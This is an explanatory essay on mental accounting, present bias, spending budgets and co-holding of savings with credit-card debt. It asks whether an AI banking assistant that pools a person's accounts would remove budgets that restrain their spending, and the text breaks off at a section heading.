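# When an AI assistant removes the budgets people use for self-control

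## How a separate account can restrain spending, and what pooling removes

Mental accounting is how people label, group and track their money, so that they treat a dollar in one account differently from a dollar in another. Suppose a woman allows herself $100 a month for going out. On payday she puts $50 into an account for the first half of the month and $50 into an account for the second half. By the 12th the first account is empty. When a friend suggests dinner, the AI assistant that manages her banking offers to pay with the $50 still in the second account.

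Standard economics supports the assistant's approach. Money is fungible, meaning that one dollar is interchangeable with another whatever its source, label or location, so the $50 marked for later would buy the same dinner as any other $50. The woman has been judging her spending half a month at a time. Economists call this narrow bracketing, which means evaluating choices singly or in small groups. The assistant uses broad bracketing, which means evaluating them all together. A pooling assistant is one that treats all of a person's accounts as one sum and advises or moves money accordingly.

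But the second account may be a commitment device, an arrangement that a person makes now to restrict or penalise her own later choices. People sometimes knowingly pay for such arrangements. In a 1956 article quoted in Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), the economist Robert Strotz admitted that he took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. An assistant that pools accounts would advise him to take nine payments and earn the interest.

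### The problem a pooling assistant solves

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts a person spends on each use of her money, let u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂) and so on be the satisfaction each amount brings, and let W be everything she has. The assistant's problem is to

maximise u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ W.

When the assistant divides money to maximize total satisfaction, the last dollar adds the same satisfaction in every use that gets any money. If the last dollar spent on clothes added more than the last dollar spent on restaurants, moving a dollar from restaurants to clothes would raise the total, so the assistant would keep moving dollars until the difference was gone. The uses can be different goods or the same good at different dates.

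A separate account adds a second constraint, such as x₁ ≤ 50. Dropping it cannot lower the best attainable sum, because every division of the money that was possible with the limit is still possible without it. This argument holds if the person will rank the options the same way when she spends the money as she does today. In that case, an internal limit cannot improve the result and may worsen it.

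Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in a draft of *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, started from the observation that people often restrict their own choices. Their favourite puzzle was the Christmas club, a savings account that people pay into through the year to cover their Christmas spending. People joined these clubs even though, for many years, they paid no interest and an ordinary savings account looked better in every respect.

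People may also keep separate accounts for reasons other than self-control. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper on Thaler's Nobel prize, describes mental accounting as a way to simplify the economic environment and cope with cognitive limits, though it leads to some poor decisions. A person who keeps separate accounts only to avoid arithmetic loses little when a machine does it for her. So the case for leaving her accounts alone has to depend mostly on whether they restrain her spending.

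### When later choices depart from earlier plans

Present bias means giving extra weight to the present each time a choice arrives, which leads people to abandon earlier plans. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, illustrates it by asking whether people would rather have a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute massage in an hour, then asking the same question with both offers pushed back a week. In this pattern, people choose the longer massage when both are a week away, but the shorter one when they can have it now.

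The usual formula is the beta-delta model, which Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and to Laibson in 1997. A person at date t values her present and future satisfactions as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …).

Here δ represents ordinary patience and discounts each further period by the same proportion, while β is a single extra discount on everything that is not happening now. With β = 1, the formula reduces to standard discounting and people keep to their plans. With β below 1, they may reverse them. For example, if β = 0.5, and we ignore δ and value a massage by its minutes, a 15-minute massage now is worth 15 and a 20-minute massage an hour later is worth 10, so the person takes the short one. A week ahead, the values are 7.5 and 10, so she prefers to wait the extra hour. Her preference reverses because β discounts both massages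 equally while they are in the future, but discounts only the longer one once the short one is available.

The effect of present bias depends a good deal on whether a person foresees it. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person who foresees her own bias sophisticated and one who does not naive. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan adapt an example from them in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016). Suppose a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and the person counts today's effort double, which is equivalent to β = 0.5. On Thursday the naive person compares 2 now with 1.5 tomorrow and waits, sure that she will write the report on Friday. On Friday she compares 3 with 2.25 and waits again. The sophisticated person knows on Thursday that she would also wait on Friday, so she compares 2 now with 2.25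 on Saturday and writes the report on Thursday.

Only a sophisticated person has reason to seek out a commitment device, since a naive one doesn't expect to have trouble controlling herself later. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore count Christmas clubs and fat farms (residential diet camps) as evidence of sophistication, though they think most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. But on the 12th of the month, even a sophisticated woman may accept the assistant's offer. Unlike a naive woman, who expects to be careful later, she may know that she won't be and accept anyway because she wants dinner now.

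### Planner and doer

In the published version of the self-control paper, Thaler and Shefrin (1981) call the two sides of this conflict the planner and the doer. The planner is the part of a person that sets long-run plans, and the doer is the part that acts in the moment. In the 1978 draft, Shefrin and Thaler treat the person as an organisation with one planner and a separate doer for every period. Each doer controls, and cares only about, spending in its own period. Left alone with access to credit, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything, leaving nothing for later doers.

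The planner can restrain the doer's spending in two ways. She can make the doer feel guilty about spending, which lowers consumption but also makes the remaining consumption less enjoyable. Or she can impose a rule that limits what the doer is able to spend, such as a ban on borrowing, which makes guilt unnecessary. Shefrin and Thaler compare her to a bank owner who hires a loan officer. The owner might trust her own judgment when interviewing applicants but make the officer follow a scoring formula, because the officer does not share her interest in the profits. The formula discards information, and the owner accepts that loss in exchange for control.

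A separate account is a rule of this kind. An assistant that pools the accounts removes the rule, so the planner has only guilt left to restrain spending.

### What pooling costs in a two-period example

The loss is easy to calculate in a small case. The woman has $100 to spend over two periods and earns no interest. Her satisfaction from spending c dollars in a period is ln(c), so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. In this example, δ = 1 and β = 0.5.

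Before the month begins, both periods are in the future, so β cancels. The planner therefore maximises ln c₁ + ln c₂ by splitting the money equally. Two accounts of $50 produce that split.

Now the assistant pools the money. The first-period self gives the future half weight, which makes her closer to a beta-delta self than to Shefrin and Thaler's wholly selfish doer, who gives it none. She maximises ln c₁ + 0.5 ln c₂. At her optimum, the last dollar spent in each period is worth the same to her, so 1/c₁ = 0.5/c₂. She therefore spends $66.7 in the first period and leaves half as much, $33.3, for the second. Foresight would not help, because the second-period self can only spend what remains.

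We can measure this loss in dollars by finding the evenly divided sum that the planner would value as much as the pooled outcome. With logarithmic utility, two divisions are equally good when their products are equal. The product of 66.7 and 33.3 is about 2,222, whose square root is 47.1, so the planner would be just as satisfied with 47.1 in each period, or about $94.3 in all. Pooling therefore costs her the equivalent of about $5.70 out of $100.

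Pooling may still leave the planner better off if it brings in enough money, through better interest or avoided fees. But the first-period self will take two thirds of any larger total as well. For the planner to be no worse off than with her two accounts, pooling must add about 6.1 percent to the woman's resources, bringing the total to about $106.1. In general, the required gain is (1 + β)/(2√β) − 1.

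This analysis uses the planner's view as the measure of welfare, an assumption that will need testing. If asked on the 12th, the first-period self would consider the pooled outcome an improvement.

Laibson reached a comparable result in a much richer model, without the planner. His consumer lives through many periods and holds most of her wealth in an asset that takes one period to turn into cash. The delay keeps each self from spending what earlier selves put away. Laibson then introduces instant credit, which lets her borrow against the asset and spend any of her wealth at any time. A pooling assistant with authority to move money would do much the same for one household. He asks how large a one-time payment the self in charge when the credit arrives would need to accept it. That self gains because she can spend more now, but she also loses because all her later selves can do the same,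 and under most settings of the model the loss is bigger.

| β | First-period spending from a pooled $100 | Gain needed to break even, two-period example | Payment needed in Laibson's model, percent of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $50.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | $55.6 | 0.6% | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | $62.5 | 3.3% | 9.0 |
| 0.4 | $71.4 | 10.7% | 29.5 |
| 0.2 | $83.3 | 34.2% | 69.6 |

The last two columns use different measures. Wealth in Laibson's economy is three times output, so a payment of 9 percent of output is about 3 percent of wealth, close to the two-period figure. Both columns rise steeply as β falls, so the answer is very sensitive to β, which can't be read from a bank statement. Laibson thought β should be below two thirds, based on a review of experiments that put the one-year discount rate at a third or more. A modest improvement in interest would make up for the lost restraint if β is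 0.8, but almost certainly not if it is 0.4.

He also suggested that the spread of instant credit might help explain why Americans saved less after the mid-1980s. The share of US families with a third-party credit card rose from 16 percent in 1970 to 54 percent in 1989, and personal saving fell from an average of 7.3 percent of disposable income in 1946–1984 to 5.3 percent over the following decade. The timing fits, but that is weak evidence that credit reduced saving, so the model is more useful for explaining how restraint could disappear than for proving that it did.

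### What a lock costs when needs change

Neither calculation accounts for surprises. Laibson notes that his model leaves out the value of easy access to money in an emergency. Suppose, in the two-period example, that an unexpected need makes spending in the first half of the month worth twice as much as usual, even to the planner. She would now like to spend $66.7 first and $33.3 later. With pooled money, the first-period self overshoots again and spends $80, leaving $20. By the planner's own standard, this is still slightly better than a rigid split of $50 and $50, by the equivalent of about 0.8 percent of her money. She is therefore better off with the lock in an ordinary month and without it in this one. The two months look alike to the assistant, because in both it sees an empty account, a full one, and a customer who would like the money now.

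Galperti (2019), in *A theory of personal budgeting*, models this trade-off between commitment and flexibility with a planning self, a present-biased self and several goods. With no uncertainty, the planning self solves the problem by setting a savings floor, a minimum that must be left for later, at the level she thinks best. The present-biased self then does what the planning self wants. In the example that floor is $50. Galperti assumes that people stick to the limits they set, which he admits is not a minor assumption. The two-period figures also depend on it. If the woman spends from the second account whenever a friend calls, she loses nothing when it is merged with the first.

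Galperti shows that present bias alone does not explain why people would go further and set a category budget, a limit on one kind of spending for a period, such as $50 a week for entertainment. The planning self and the present-biased self agree on how to split this week's spending between restaurants and clothes, but disagree about how much to spend this week in total. If tastes are predictable, a cap on restaurants distorts the split, and whatever the cap achieves, a savings floor could achieve better.

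Caps on individual goods become useful when a person cannot tell in advance which good will tempt her. A savings floor loose enough for a week when she badly wants both goods may not restrain her in a week when she wants only one, and she will then overspend, mostly on that good. If her present bias is weak, a cap on that good usefully prevents some of the overspending. If the bias is strong, she overspends on everything, so the cap saves little while rationing the good she values most, and a savings floor alone serves her better. An assistant that merged her restaurant and clothing money but left her savings out of reach could therefore help a person with a strong bias, but remove a useful restraint from someone with a mild one.

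## Weekly spending budgets: Heath and Soll's experiments and what followed

A category budget restrains spending only if people track what they spend and stop when the money for that category runs out. In *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, Heath and Soll (1996) ran three studies to see whether people do this. In their best-known problem, people considered buying a ticket to a play. Some imagined that they had spent $50 on a basketball game earlier in the week, and others that they had paid a $50 parking ticket. Both groups were $50 poorer, so the two expenses should have affected them equally if they treated money as fungible. But the people who had paid for the game were less willing to buy the play ticket, because only the game had used up some of their entertainment money.

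An alternative explanation is that someone who has just been to a basketball game feels less need for another night out, which economists call satiation. Heath and Soll controlled for this with a version in which the person went to the game on a free ticket, so she had the same evening out but spent nothing from her entertainment budget.

| What happened earlier in the week | $50 poorer | Already had a night out | Entertainment money spent |
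|---|---|---|---|
| Paid $50 for a basketball game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid a $50 parking ticket | Yes | No | No |
| Went to the game on a free ticket | No | Yes | No |

The parking ticket shows how much of the reluctance comes from having less money, and the free ticket shows how much comes from having had enough entertainment. Heath and Soll conclude that budgeting explains behaviour that these two effects do not.

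### Noticing an expense and assigning it

Heath and Soll argue that to track an expense, people must first notice it and then assign it to a category. They assign it by similarity, so an expense that is typical of a category, such as a shirt for clothing, is more likely to count against that category than a less typical one, such as a pair of gloves. In the experiments, typical purchases reduced later spending in the same category and kept people from buying other typical items. Less typical purchases had a weaker effect.

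This is useful evidence that people keep a tally, because the effects of satiation or a smaller bank balance would not obviously depend on how well a purchase fits its label. But people who want to overspend can get around the tally by buying things that don't quite belong to any category, or by choosing the category that still has money in it. Dinner with friends, for example, might count as food or entertainment. Software that assigned every card payment to a category would close this loophole, but it would also make the budget stricter than the one its owner had been using.

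The experiments also show that budgets have a drawback. People set them before they know what the week will offer, so they allot too much money to some categories and too little to others, and then buy too much or too little as a result. Heath and Soll found evidence of underconsumption, in which people buy too little of a good. For example, someone might turn down a play that she would have enjoyed more than anything else she spends the money on, whereas an assistant that pooled her budgets would have told her to go.

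In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman reran 17 problems from Thaler's 1999 review *Mental accounting matters*, including Heath and Soll's, with 1,007 Americans recruited online. About 500 people answered each problem. The replication was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Li and Feldman found support for 11 of the 17 results, mixed support for 3 and none for 3. An earlier version of the paper counted 12 successes and 2 failures, so at least one verdict depended on judgment. The tally makes it unlikely that mental accounting is an artefact of small, old samples, but the overall record is only indirect support for any single result.

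A refusal to buy the play ticket is harder to interpret. The person may be making a mistake because she drew up her budget badly, or the budget may be limiting her spending as she intended. Her answer would be the same in either case, so to tell which is true we would need to know what she would have spent over the following weeks without the budget. A single choice about a play can't show that.

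### A wine limit that is too low on purpose

In his 1999 review, Thaler describes a couple who like wine with dinner but refuse to buy any bottle that costs more than $20. They accept that an occasional $30 bottle might be worth the money, but they don't trust themselves to buy one only occasionally. They expect that once they broke the $20 limit, their spending on wine would grow unreasonably. So they knowingly set the limit lower than would be best if they could rely on their own restraint.

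A pooling assistant would recommend a $30 bottle to a couple who had plenty of money in their other accounts and would enjoy it more than anything else $30 could buy them. The advice would be right for that one dinner, but the assistant would be wrong to assume that the purchase leaves later purchases unchanged. Suppose that each $30 bottle gives the couple $10 worth of enjoyment beyond its price, but that buying the first one shifts their usual weekly bottle from $12 to $18 without making them any happier. The shift costs them $312 a year, as much as they would gain from about 31 good bottles. An assistant that evaluated each bottle separately would miss this cost, because it would be bracketing the purchases too narrowly even though it had pooled all the couple's money.

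Thaler points out that such a couple would particularly enjoy an expensive bottle as a gift. They can drink it without weakening their rule, because somebody else bought it. Economists usually regard cash as at least as good a present as anything it could buy, since the recipient can buy the thing herself, but this couple would not buy the bottle.

The example depends on the couple being right about themselves. If they could have bought a $30 bottle on their anniversary and gone back to $12 bottles the next day, the ceiling only deprives them of good wine.

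### When a spending cap adds something to a savings target

The wine limit applies to one good. In Galperti's theory, such a limit is worth adding to a savings floor only for someone who has a mild present bias and can't tell in advance which good will tempt her. In his example, Ann likes buying clothes with her friend Becky and trying new restaurants with her friend Cindy, and she tends to spend too much once she is in the shop or the restaurant. She must set her limits before she knows whether she will go out that week with Becky, Cindy or both.

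In a numerical example, Ann has $100 to divide between clothes, restaurants and savings. Her satisfaction from each is the logarithm of the amount she puts into it, times a weight. Savings always have a weight of 1. Clothes have a weight of 2 when she sees Becky and 1 otherwise, and restaurants have a weight of 2 when she sees Cindy and 1 otherwise. Because satisfaction is logarithmic, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights. In a week with both friends, Ann's planner would spend $40 on clothes and $40 on restaurants and save $20. In a week with Becky alone, she would spend $50 on clothes and $25 on restaurants and save $25.

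If Ann often sees both friends, she won't want a savings floor much above $20, since it would interfere with spending she considers reasonable. But a $20 floor may not restrain her in a week when she sees only Becky. The table shows such a week for a mild present bias (β = 0.8) and a severe one (β = 0.2), with and without a $50 cap on each kind of spending. The last column gives the planner's loss, which is how much of the $100 she would give up to have her plan carried out.

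| Week with Becky | Clothes | Restaurants | Savings | Planner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own choice | $50.0 | $25.0 | $25.0 | none |
| Mild bias, $20 floor | $52.6 | $26.3 | $21.1 | $0.45 |
| Mild bias, $20 floor and $50 caps | $50.0 | $27.8 | $22.2 | $0.31 |
| Severe bias, $20 floor | $53.3 | $26.7 | $20.0 | $0.74 |
| Severe bias, $20 floor and $50 caps | $50.0 | $30.0 | $20.0 | $1.02 |

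With a mild bias, Ann saves $21.1 of her own accord, so the floor has no effect. The cap then cuts her spending on clothes by $2.6. Each extra dollar she spends on restaurants brings her less satisfaction than the one before, so she moves a little over half of that money there and saves the rest. Galperti explains that a cap on one good can increase saving because it makes people split their spending in a way they don't like, which makes overspending less rewarding.

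If Ann's bias is severe, she would save almost nothing when left alone, so the floor determines how much she saves. The cap then only moves money from clothes to restaurants, so her total spending stays the same but is divided worse.

Even the successful cap is worth only 14 cents a week in this example, and it can lose much more than that in an unusual week. Suppose Ann needs a winter coat, so clothes have a weight of 3. Her planner would now spend $60 on clothes and $20 on restaurants and save $20. With a mild bias and only the $20 floor, Ann does exactly that. With the caps, she can spend only $50 on clothes, and the planner loses about $2.24, as much as the cap saves in 16 ordinary weeks. If such surprises come up more often than that, Ann should raise the cap or drop it.

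Galperti also finds cases in which a person should have caps and no savings floor. Suppose going out with both friends makes Ann want, reasonably, to spend much more than usual. A floor would have to be very low to allow for that. Her two caps already limit her total spending, and a floor high enough to limit it further would make her save too much in the weeks when spending matters most.

Galperti's theory explains why people budget for things like sports tickets and blue jeans, as Heath and Soll found they do. If budgets were only a defence against particular temptations, we would expect them mainly for things like alcohol and sweets. In Galperti's model, Ann overspends generally, and in some weeks she happens to do so on clothes, though she has no special weakness for them. He also argues that a wish to simplify one's finances doesn't explain why budgets are so often too tight, since a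 person who wanted only simplicity could choose round numbers that were, on average, about right.

The evidence on who uses budgets is more ambiguous. Galperti cites a 2011 survey by Antonides and colleagues, in which people with a short-term outlook were less likely to budget than those with a long-term one. That fits his prediction that a strong present bias makes category budgets useless. But, as he acknowledges, people with a strong bias may instead budget less because they don't realise they have a problem or can't stick to a budget. He adds that a person sets her limits according to how biased she expects to be, so someone with a severe bias who thinks it is mild may adopt category budgets that make her worse off. An assistant therefore can't conclude that a budget suits a person just because she chose it.

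### Budgets as a defence against high prices

The reasons for keeping a budget discussed so far depend on some weakness in the person who keeps it. In *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting*, Burgh, Melo and Shum (2026) give a reason that would apply even to someone with perfect self-control. In their theory, a fixed budget protects a buyer from sellers who would otherwise raise their prices.

Suppose a restaurant can serve a customer up to six meals a month at no extra cost, and each meal is worth $30 to her. If she has a fixed budget of $60, she buys six meals at $10 or three at $20. The restaurant takes in $60 either way, so it gains nothing by raising the price. Economists call her demand unit-elastic, meaning that the number of meals she buys is inversely proportional to the price. If she instead has no budget and has decided to eat out six times a month, the restaurant can charge just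 under $30 a meal and take in nearly $180.

Burgh and colleagues call a spending rule markup-proof if the seller can never gain by holding back supply to charge more. They show that a rule is markup-proof exactly when the buyer's total spending on the good never rises with its price. Many rules meet this condition, such as refusing to buy anything at a price above $12. But among the markup-proof rules that never cost her more than $60, the fixed $60 budget gives her the most meals at every price.

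This protection comes from the budget's rigidity. A pooling assistant that recalculates the best division of a person's money whenever prices change may spend more on a category because it has become more expensive. This happens when the categories are complements, meaning that the person values them mainly in combination. In one version of the model used by Burgh and colleagues, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, someone with $100 to spend on two such categories puts $50 into each when their prices are equal. If the price of the first category quadruples, she does best to spend about $67 on it and $33 on the other. If its price rises ninefold, she spends $75 on it. A seller with no competitors could therefore keep raising the price and take a growing share of her income, whereas a rigid budget would limit him to $50.

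When the categories are substitutes, she moves her money elsewhere as the price rises, so flexible spending protects her too. At any given price, she does at least as well by recalculating as by sticking to the budget. Recalculating harms her only because the seller expects it and sets a higher price.

Burgh and colleagues also work out when the protection is worth the loss of flexibility. Their consumer divides her income between two categories without knowing which one she will value more. If v̄ is the average value of a unit to her, Δ is how far the actual value may lie above or below that average, p is the competitive price and pᴺ is the price she would face without a budget, then she should commit to a budget if

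pᴺ/p > 1 + Δ/v̄.

Suppose a unit turns out to be worth either $15 or $5. The average is $10 and Δ is $5, so a budget is worthwhile only if it saves her from a markup of more than 50 percent. Competition quickly weakens the case for a budget. If the competitive price is $8, a single seller would charge her $15, a markup of about 88 percent, so she should have a budget. With two sellers, the price in their model falls to $11.50, a markup of about 44 percent, so she should stay flexible.

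The case for a budget is also stronger if tracking prices and needs takes effort, because a person with a fixed budget can skip that work. An AI assistant could do the tracking with almost no effort, which would remove this second reason for having a budget but leave the first.

The theory has serious limits, partly because it assumes that an extra unit costs the seller nothing to provide. If a customer budgets $60 for restaurant meals that cost $4 each to make, the restaurant makes a profit of $36 from selling her six meals at $10 and $48 from selling her three at $20, so it will raise the price despite her budget. She still spends no more than $60, but she gets fewer meals. The argument therefore fits streaming services and software better than restaurants and groceries. The basic model also assumes that the seller has only one customer, whereas a supermarket sets its prices for thousands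 of people and won't change them because one shopper has a budget. The mechanism would matter more if sellers set a separate price for each buyer, or if many households used assistants that responded to prices in the same way.

Burgh and colleagues offer no data, but they make the testable prediction that people will keep tighter budgets in categories with few sellers. A self-control theory gives no reason to expect that pattern, so finding it would be good evidence that budgets have this second function.

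### Whether budgets reduce spending

Budgeting is common. Fei, Bartels and Zhang (2024), in *Consumers' Mental Representation of Expenditures*, cite a survey in which 80 percent of people said they had budgeted at some point, formally or informally. The same research found that people who budget are financially better off. Fernbach, Kan and Lynch found that when money is tight, people who budget do more to decide which purchases matter most, and that they report less overspending and impulsive shopping than people who don't budget.

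These comparisons are encouraging, but they don't show that budgets cause the difference. People who are careful with money are probably more likely to keep a budget. And someone who thinks of herself as a budgeter may forget an impulsive purchase or be reluctant to report it. A better test would assign budgets at random and measure total spending from bank records. Total spending matters because someone who obeys her clothes budget may spend the money on restaurants instead, as Ann does when her bias is severe.

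A budget can also increase spending. Larson and Hamilton (2012), in *When Budgeting Backfires*, found that people who thought about a price limit before they looked at the products sometimes chose more expensive ones. Setting a limit settled the question of price, so they focused more on quality when they compared the options. A $20 ceiling protects Thaler's couple from $30 bottles, but it may also make a $19 bottle seem sensible to them when they would otherwise have bought one for $12.

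Choe and Kan (2021), in *Budget Depreciation*, found that people who set a budget long before a purchase spent more than people who set it shortly before. They argue that deciding to part with money is slightly painful, much as paying is, and that the pain has faded by the time of the purchase. This seems to conflict with the theory of commitment devices, in which people benefit from deciding before temptation arrives. The two ideas are compatible, since early planning may help a person choose a better limit while making it easier to spend right up to it. So an assistant shouldn't assume that the earliest budget is the most effective one.

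Money left over in a category can have a similar effect. When petrol prices fall, people who have set aside a fixed amount for petrol have a surplus. Fei and colleagues cite research by Hastings and Shapiro suggesting that people may spend this surplus on premium petrol, when they could have saved it or bought something they wanted more. In this case the budget is a target as much as a limit, and an assistant that pools budgets would help by moving the surplus.

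Budgets also tend to miss exceptional expenses. In *The Exception Is the Rule*, Sussman and Alter (2012) report seven studies comparing ordinary, common purchases with exceptional ones such as electronics and celebrations. People were fairly good at budgeting for ordinary purchases, but they underestimated their total spending on exceptional ones and overspent on each. A new laptop in March and a wedding in June each look like a one-off, even though some such expense comes up every few months. Broad bracketing, or considering these purchases together, would help. An AI assistant could use a year of bank records to estimate their total cost and suggest that the person set aside money for them, without changing their weekly budgets.

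Some purchases that look like lapses are part of the budget. In a field study of more than 300 grocery shoppers, Stilley, Inman and Wakefield examined how people leave slack in their mental budgets for unplanned purchases. A shopper might expect to spend $70 on the items on her list and allow herself $85 in total. If she also buys $12 worth of unlisted items, she has kept to her budget, though someone comparing her receipt with her list would think she hadn't.

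The largest body of evidence on what people do after they overspend comes from Fei and colleagues. They first asked people to sort common expenses into piles and then combine the piles into larger ones. This produced a hierarchy in which cereal, for instance, might belong to breakfast food, and breakfast food to food in general. People largely agreed on these hierarchies, and each person's hierarchy stayed fairly stable over three months. In laboratory studies and in records of 6.5 million grocery trips over twelve years, people who overspent on one item were more likely to cut back on items close to it in the hierarchy than on items further away.

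This suggests that people correct for overspending without being told to, even if they have no formal budget. But the grocery data raise the same question as the basketball game. A household that has bought a lot of steak may buy fewer pork ribs because its freezer is full. Fei and colleagues argue that closeness in the hierarchy differs from substitution, since people also group things they use together, such as steak and steak sauce. The laboratory studies support them to some extent, because the researchers can describe an overspend without changing how much food participants have at home. A household can also cut back on related items and still end the month over budget, so a pattern of adjustment doesn't show how much it restrained its spending overall.

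If people do correct their spending in this way, it matters how broadly an assistant pools their money. A single figure for all groceries would still show a shopper that she had spent too much, but it might not prompt her to cut back on the snacks that caused the overspending. There is also no standard set of categories that an assistant could safely preserve for everyone. In *How Consumers Budget*, Zhang, Sussman and colleagues found that some people separate only necessities from discretionary spending, while others have separate categories for internet, water and gas. Merging restaurants with clothes would change nothing for a person who already counted both as discretionary, but for someone like Ann, with a mild bias and a cap on each, it would remove the limit that was restraining her spending.

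## Savings kept alongside credit-card debt

Some people keep low-interest savings while carrying high-interest debt that the savings could repay, which economists call co-holding. Suppose a woman has $3,000 in a savings account that pays 4 percent a year and owes $3,000 on a credit card that charges 22 percent. Her savings earn $120 a year and her debt costs $660, so keeping both costs her $540 a year. She would be richer if she used the savings to repay the debt, whereas merging her restaurant money with her clothes money wouldn't make her richer by itself, because both sums earn the same interest.

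If a cardholder keeps $3,000 in savings alongside credit-card debt, an assistant that pools her money would use the savings to repay the card at once. The financial argument for pooling is clearest here, because the interest saved is certain, unlike the return on an investment. She also seems to lose no protection against emergencies, because she can borrow the $3,000 again, but she may then borrow it for things she doesn't need.

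### Accounts that tempt people more and less

In *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*, Shefrin and Thaler (1988) divide a household's wealth into three mental accounts: current income, current assets and future income. They assume that people are most tempted to spend current income and least tempted to spend future income. Thaler's 1999 review adds home equity, the part of a house's value that the owner doesn't owe to a lender, between current assets and future income. People therefore spend most of an extra dollar in wages, less of an extra dollar in a savings account, and very little of an extra dollar in their home or pension.

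In the standard theory, someone who expects to live another 40 years and gains $1,000 would spend about $25 more a year, ignoring interest, whichever account the money went into. In Shefrin and Thaler's theory, she would spend most of it within the year if her employer added it to her monthly pay, but hardly any if her employer put it into her pension.

Unused credit has no obvious place in this hierarchy. When the assistant repays the card, it turns $3,000 of savings into $3,000 of unused credit. If the woman finds the credit less tempting than the savings, repayment both saves her interest and helps her restrain her spending. But if she has to make a transfer to reach her savings and carries the card in her purse, she may find the credit more tempting, and repayment then makes the money easier for the doer to spend.

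### How many people co-hold, and what they pay

Gross and Souleles (2001), in *Do Liquidity Constraints And Interest Rates Matter For Consumer Behavior?*, studied a large set of credit-card accounts and noted that conventional models could not easily explain why so many people borrow on their cards while holding low-yielding assets. According to *Elastic Plastic*, a Knowledge at Wharton article about their research, more than 90 percent of people with card debt have some money in checking or savings accounts. That figure exaggerates the puzzle, since almost everyone needs a little cash for the next bill.

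Narrower definitions give lower figures. In US surveys, about 25 to 30 percent of households co-hold. In the UK, Gathergood and Weber (2014) found in *Self-control, Financial Literacy and the Co-holding Puzzle* that about 12 percent of households co-held. These households owed £3,800 on average and could have repaid all of it immediately from their liquid assets.

Surveys usually record balances at one moment, so they can't show whether people co-hold savings and debt for a week or for years. *The Coholding Puzzle* (Gathergood and Olafsson, 2024) used daily records from 11,551 people in Iceland, where most unsecured borrowing is by bank overdraft. Overdrafts cost about 13 percent a year and deposits paid almost nothing. People co-held on 15 percent of days, but 23.5 percent of months included at least one such day. The median spell lasted nine days. Among people who ever co-held, the average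 cost was about $47 a year and the median about $12, though 5 percent paid more than $208.

Co-holding looks more serious in Australia. Batista's University of Chicago dissertation found that about 23 percent of credit-card users at the country's largest bank co-held, meaning they kept at least A$500 in savings and at least A$500 in card debt for three consecutive billing periods. In a smaller sample, the median co-holder co-held in 23 of 38 months and could have saved about A$285 a year. More than a third had enough liquid assets to clear their debt with money left over.

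The two studies differ partly because Batista selected people who persistently held savings alongside card debt. Together they suggest that an assistant could gain little for the many people who hold both for a few days before a bill is due, but much more for a smaller group who do so for most of the year.

The repayment argument doesn't apply to borrowers who have no spare cash. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues tested a credit-card enrolment screen that made it harder to choose automatic payment of exactly the minimum. After six months, 23 percent fewer people were paying only the minimum, but their debt had not fallen significantly. Some had chosen automatic payments only slightly above the minimum, and people also missed more payments. The researchers think the best explanation is that cardholders often lacked cash. An assistant that put every available dollar toward debt could leave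 such people unable to pay their rent.

### Whether people know what it costs

If co-holders haven't noticed that repaying their debt could save them money, an assistant that repaid it would be doing what they wanted. Batista and the Australian bank tested that possibility with 125,328 co-holding customers in early 2020. A third received no message. Another third saw a notice in the bank's app saying that they usually had at least A$500 available to pay their card debt. The remaining third were also told that paying off A$100 could save them about A$20 a year in interest, while keeping it in savings would earn them about A$1. Customers could tap a button to pay immediately.

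Customers who received either message repaid A$1,383 on average, compared with A$1,364 in the control group. The difference of about A$20 was not statistically significant, and even the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, A$47, was less than 1 percent of the average balance of about A$6,500. Customers responded in other ways, such as making slightly more frequent payments, so at least some of them had read the messages. Batista, Mao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Disclosing the Costs of Co-holding Liquid Assets and High-interest Debt* that the results cast doubt on explanations based on limited attention or missing information.

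A separate online survey of 107 co-holders supports the same conclusion. In it, 76 percent said they knew they could save money by using their assets to pay down their debt, and 7 percent said they didn't. When told, everyone who hadn't known gave reasons for keeping both the savings and the debt. The sample is small, and people may not like admitting that they overlooked something so simple, but the experiment doesn't depend on such admissions.

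The Icelandic data also hint that inattention may not explain co-holding. They come from an app that shows people all their accounts in one place, as a pooling assistant would, yet 40 percent of the people in the data co-held at some point. Gathergood and Olafsson found no sign that people began to co-hold after losing a job, falling ill or losing income, as they might if a crisis had distracted them.

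An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that holding both balances is an oversight and use the savings to pay down the debt without asking, even though some co-holders may have made a bad decision.

### Keeping cash to spend

Some people may keep savings because they need cash for payments they can't make by card, and borrowing cash on a credit card is expensive. This is Telyukova's explanation, as summarised by Gathergood and Olafsson. A woman whose landlord refuses cards would be unwise to use her rent money to repay her card, even if it charges 22 percent interest. That need justifies keeping enough for perhaps a month or two of such payments. The explanation is less convincing for people whose savings are larger than their whole debt.

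People may keep savings alongside credit-card debt because they need cash for things they can't charge to a card. That can't explain why people in Iceland keep savings alongside overdrafts, because an overdraft there can pay for anything a positive balance can.

Batista, working with Mao and Sussman, proposes a variation in which people keep cash because they prefer to use debit cards for everyday purchases. Debit payments show up in the account immediately, which helps them keep track of their spending. If such a person builds up card debt after a large unexpected expense, she can repay it only by giving up the cash she uses for groceries. If the theory is right, encouraging people to use credit cards should make them more willing to repay their card debt, because they would then need less cash. Batista reports experiments in which changing people's payment preferences did affect their repayment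 decisions. An assistant that used such a person's cash to clear her debt would push her everyday spending onto the card, where she finds it harder to control.

### Using debt to limit a shopper

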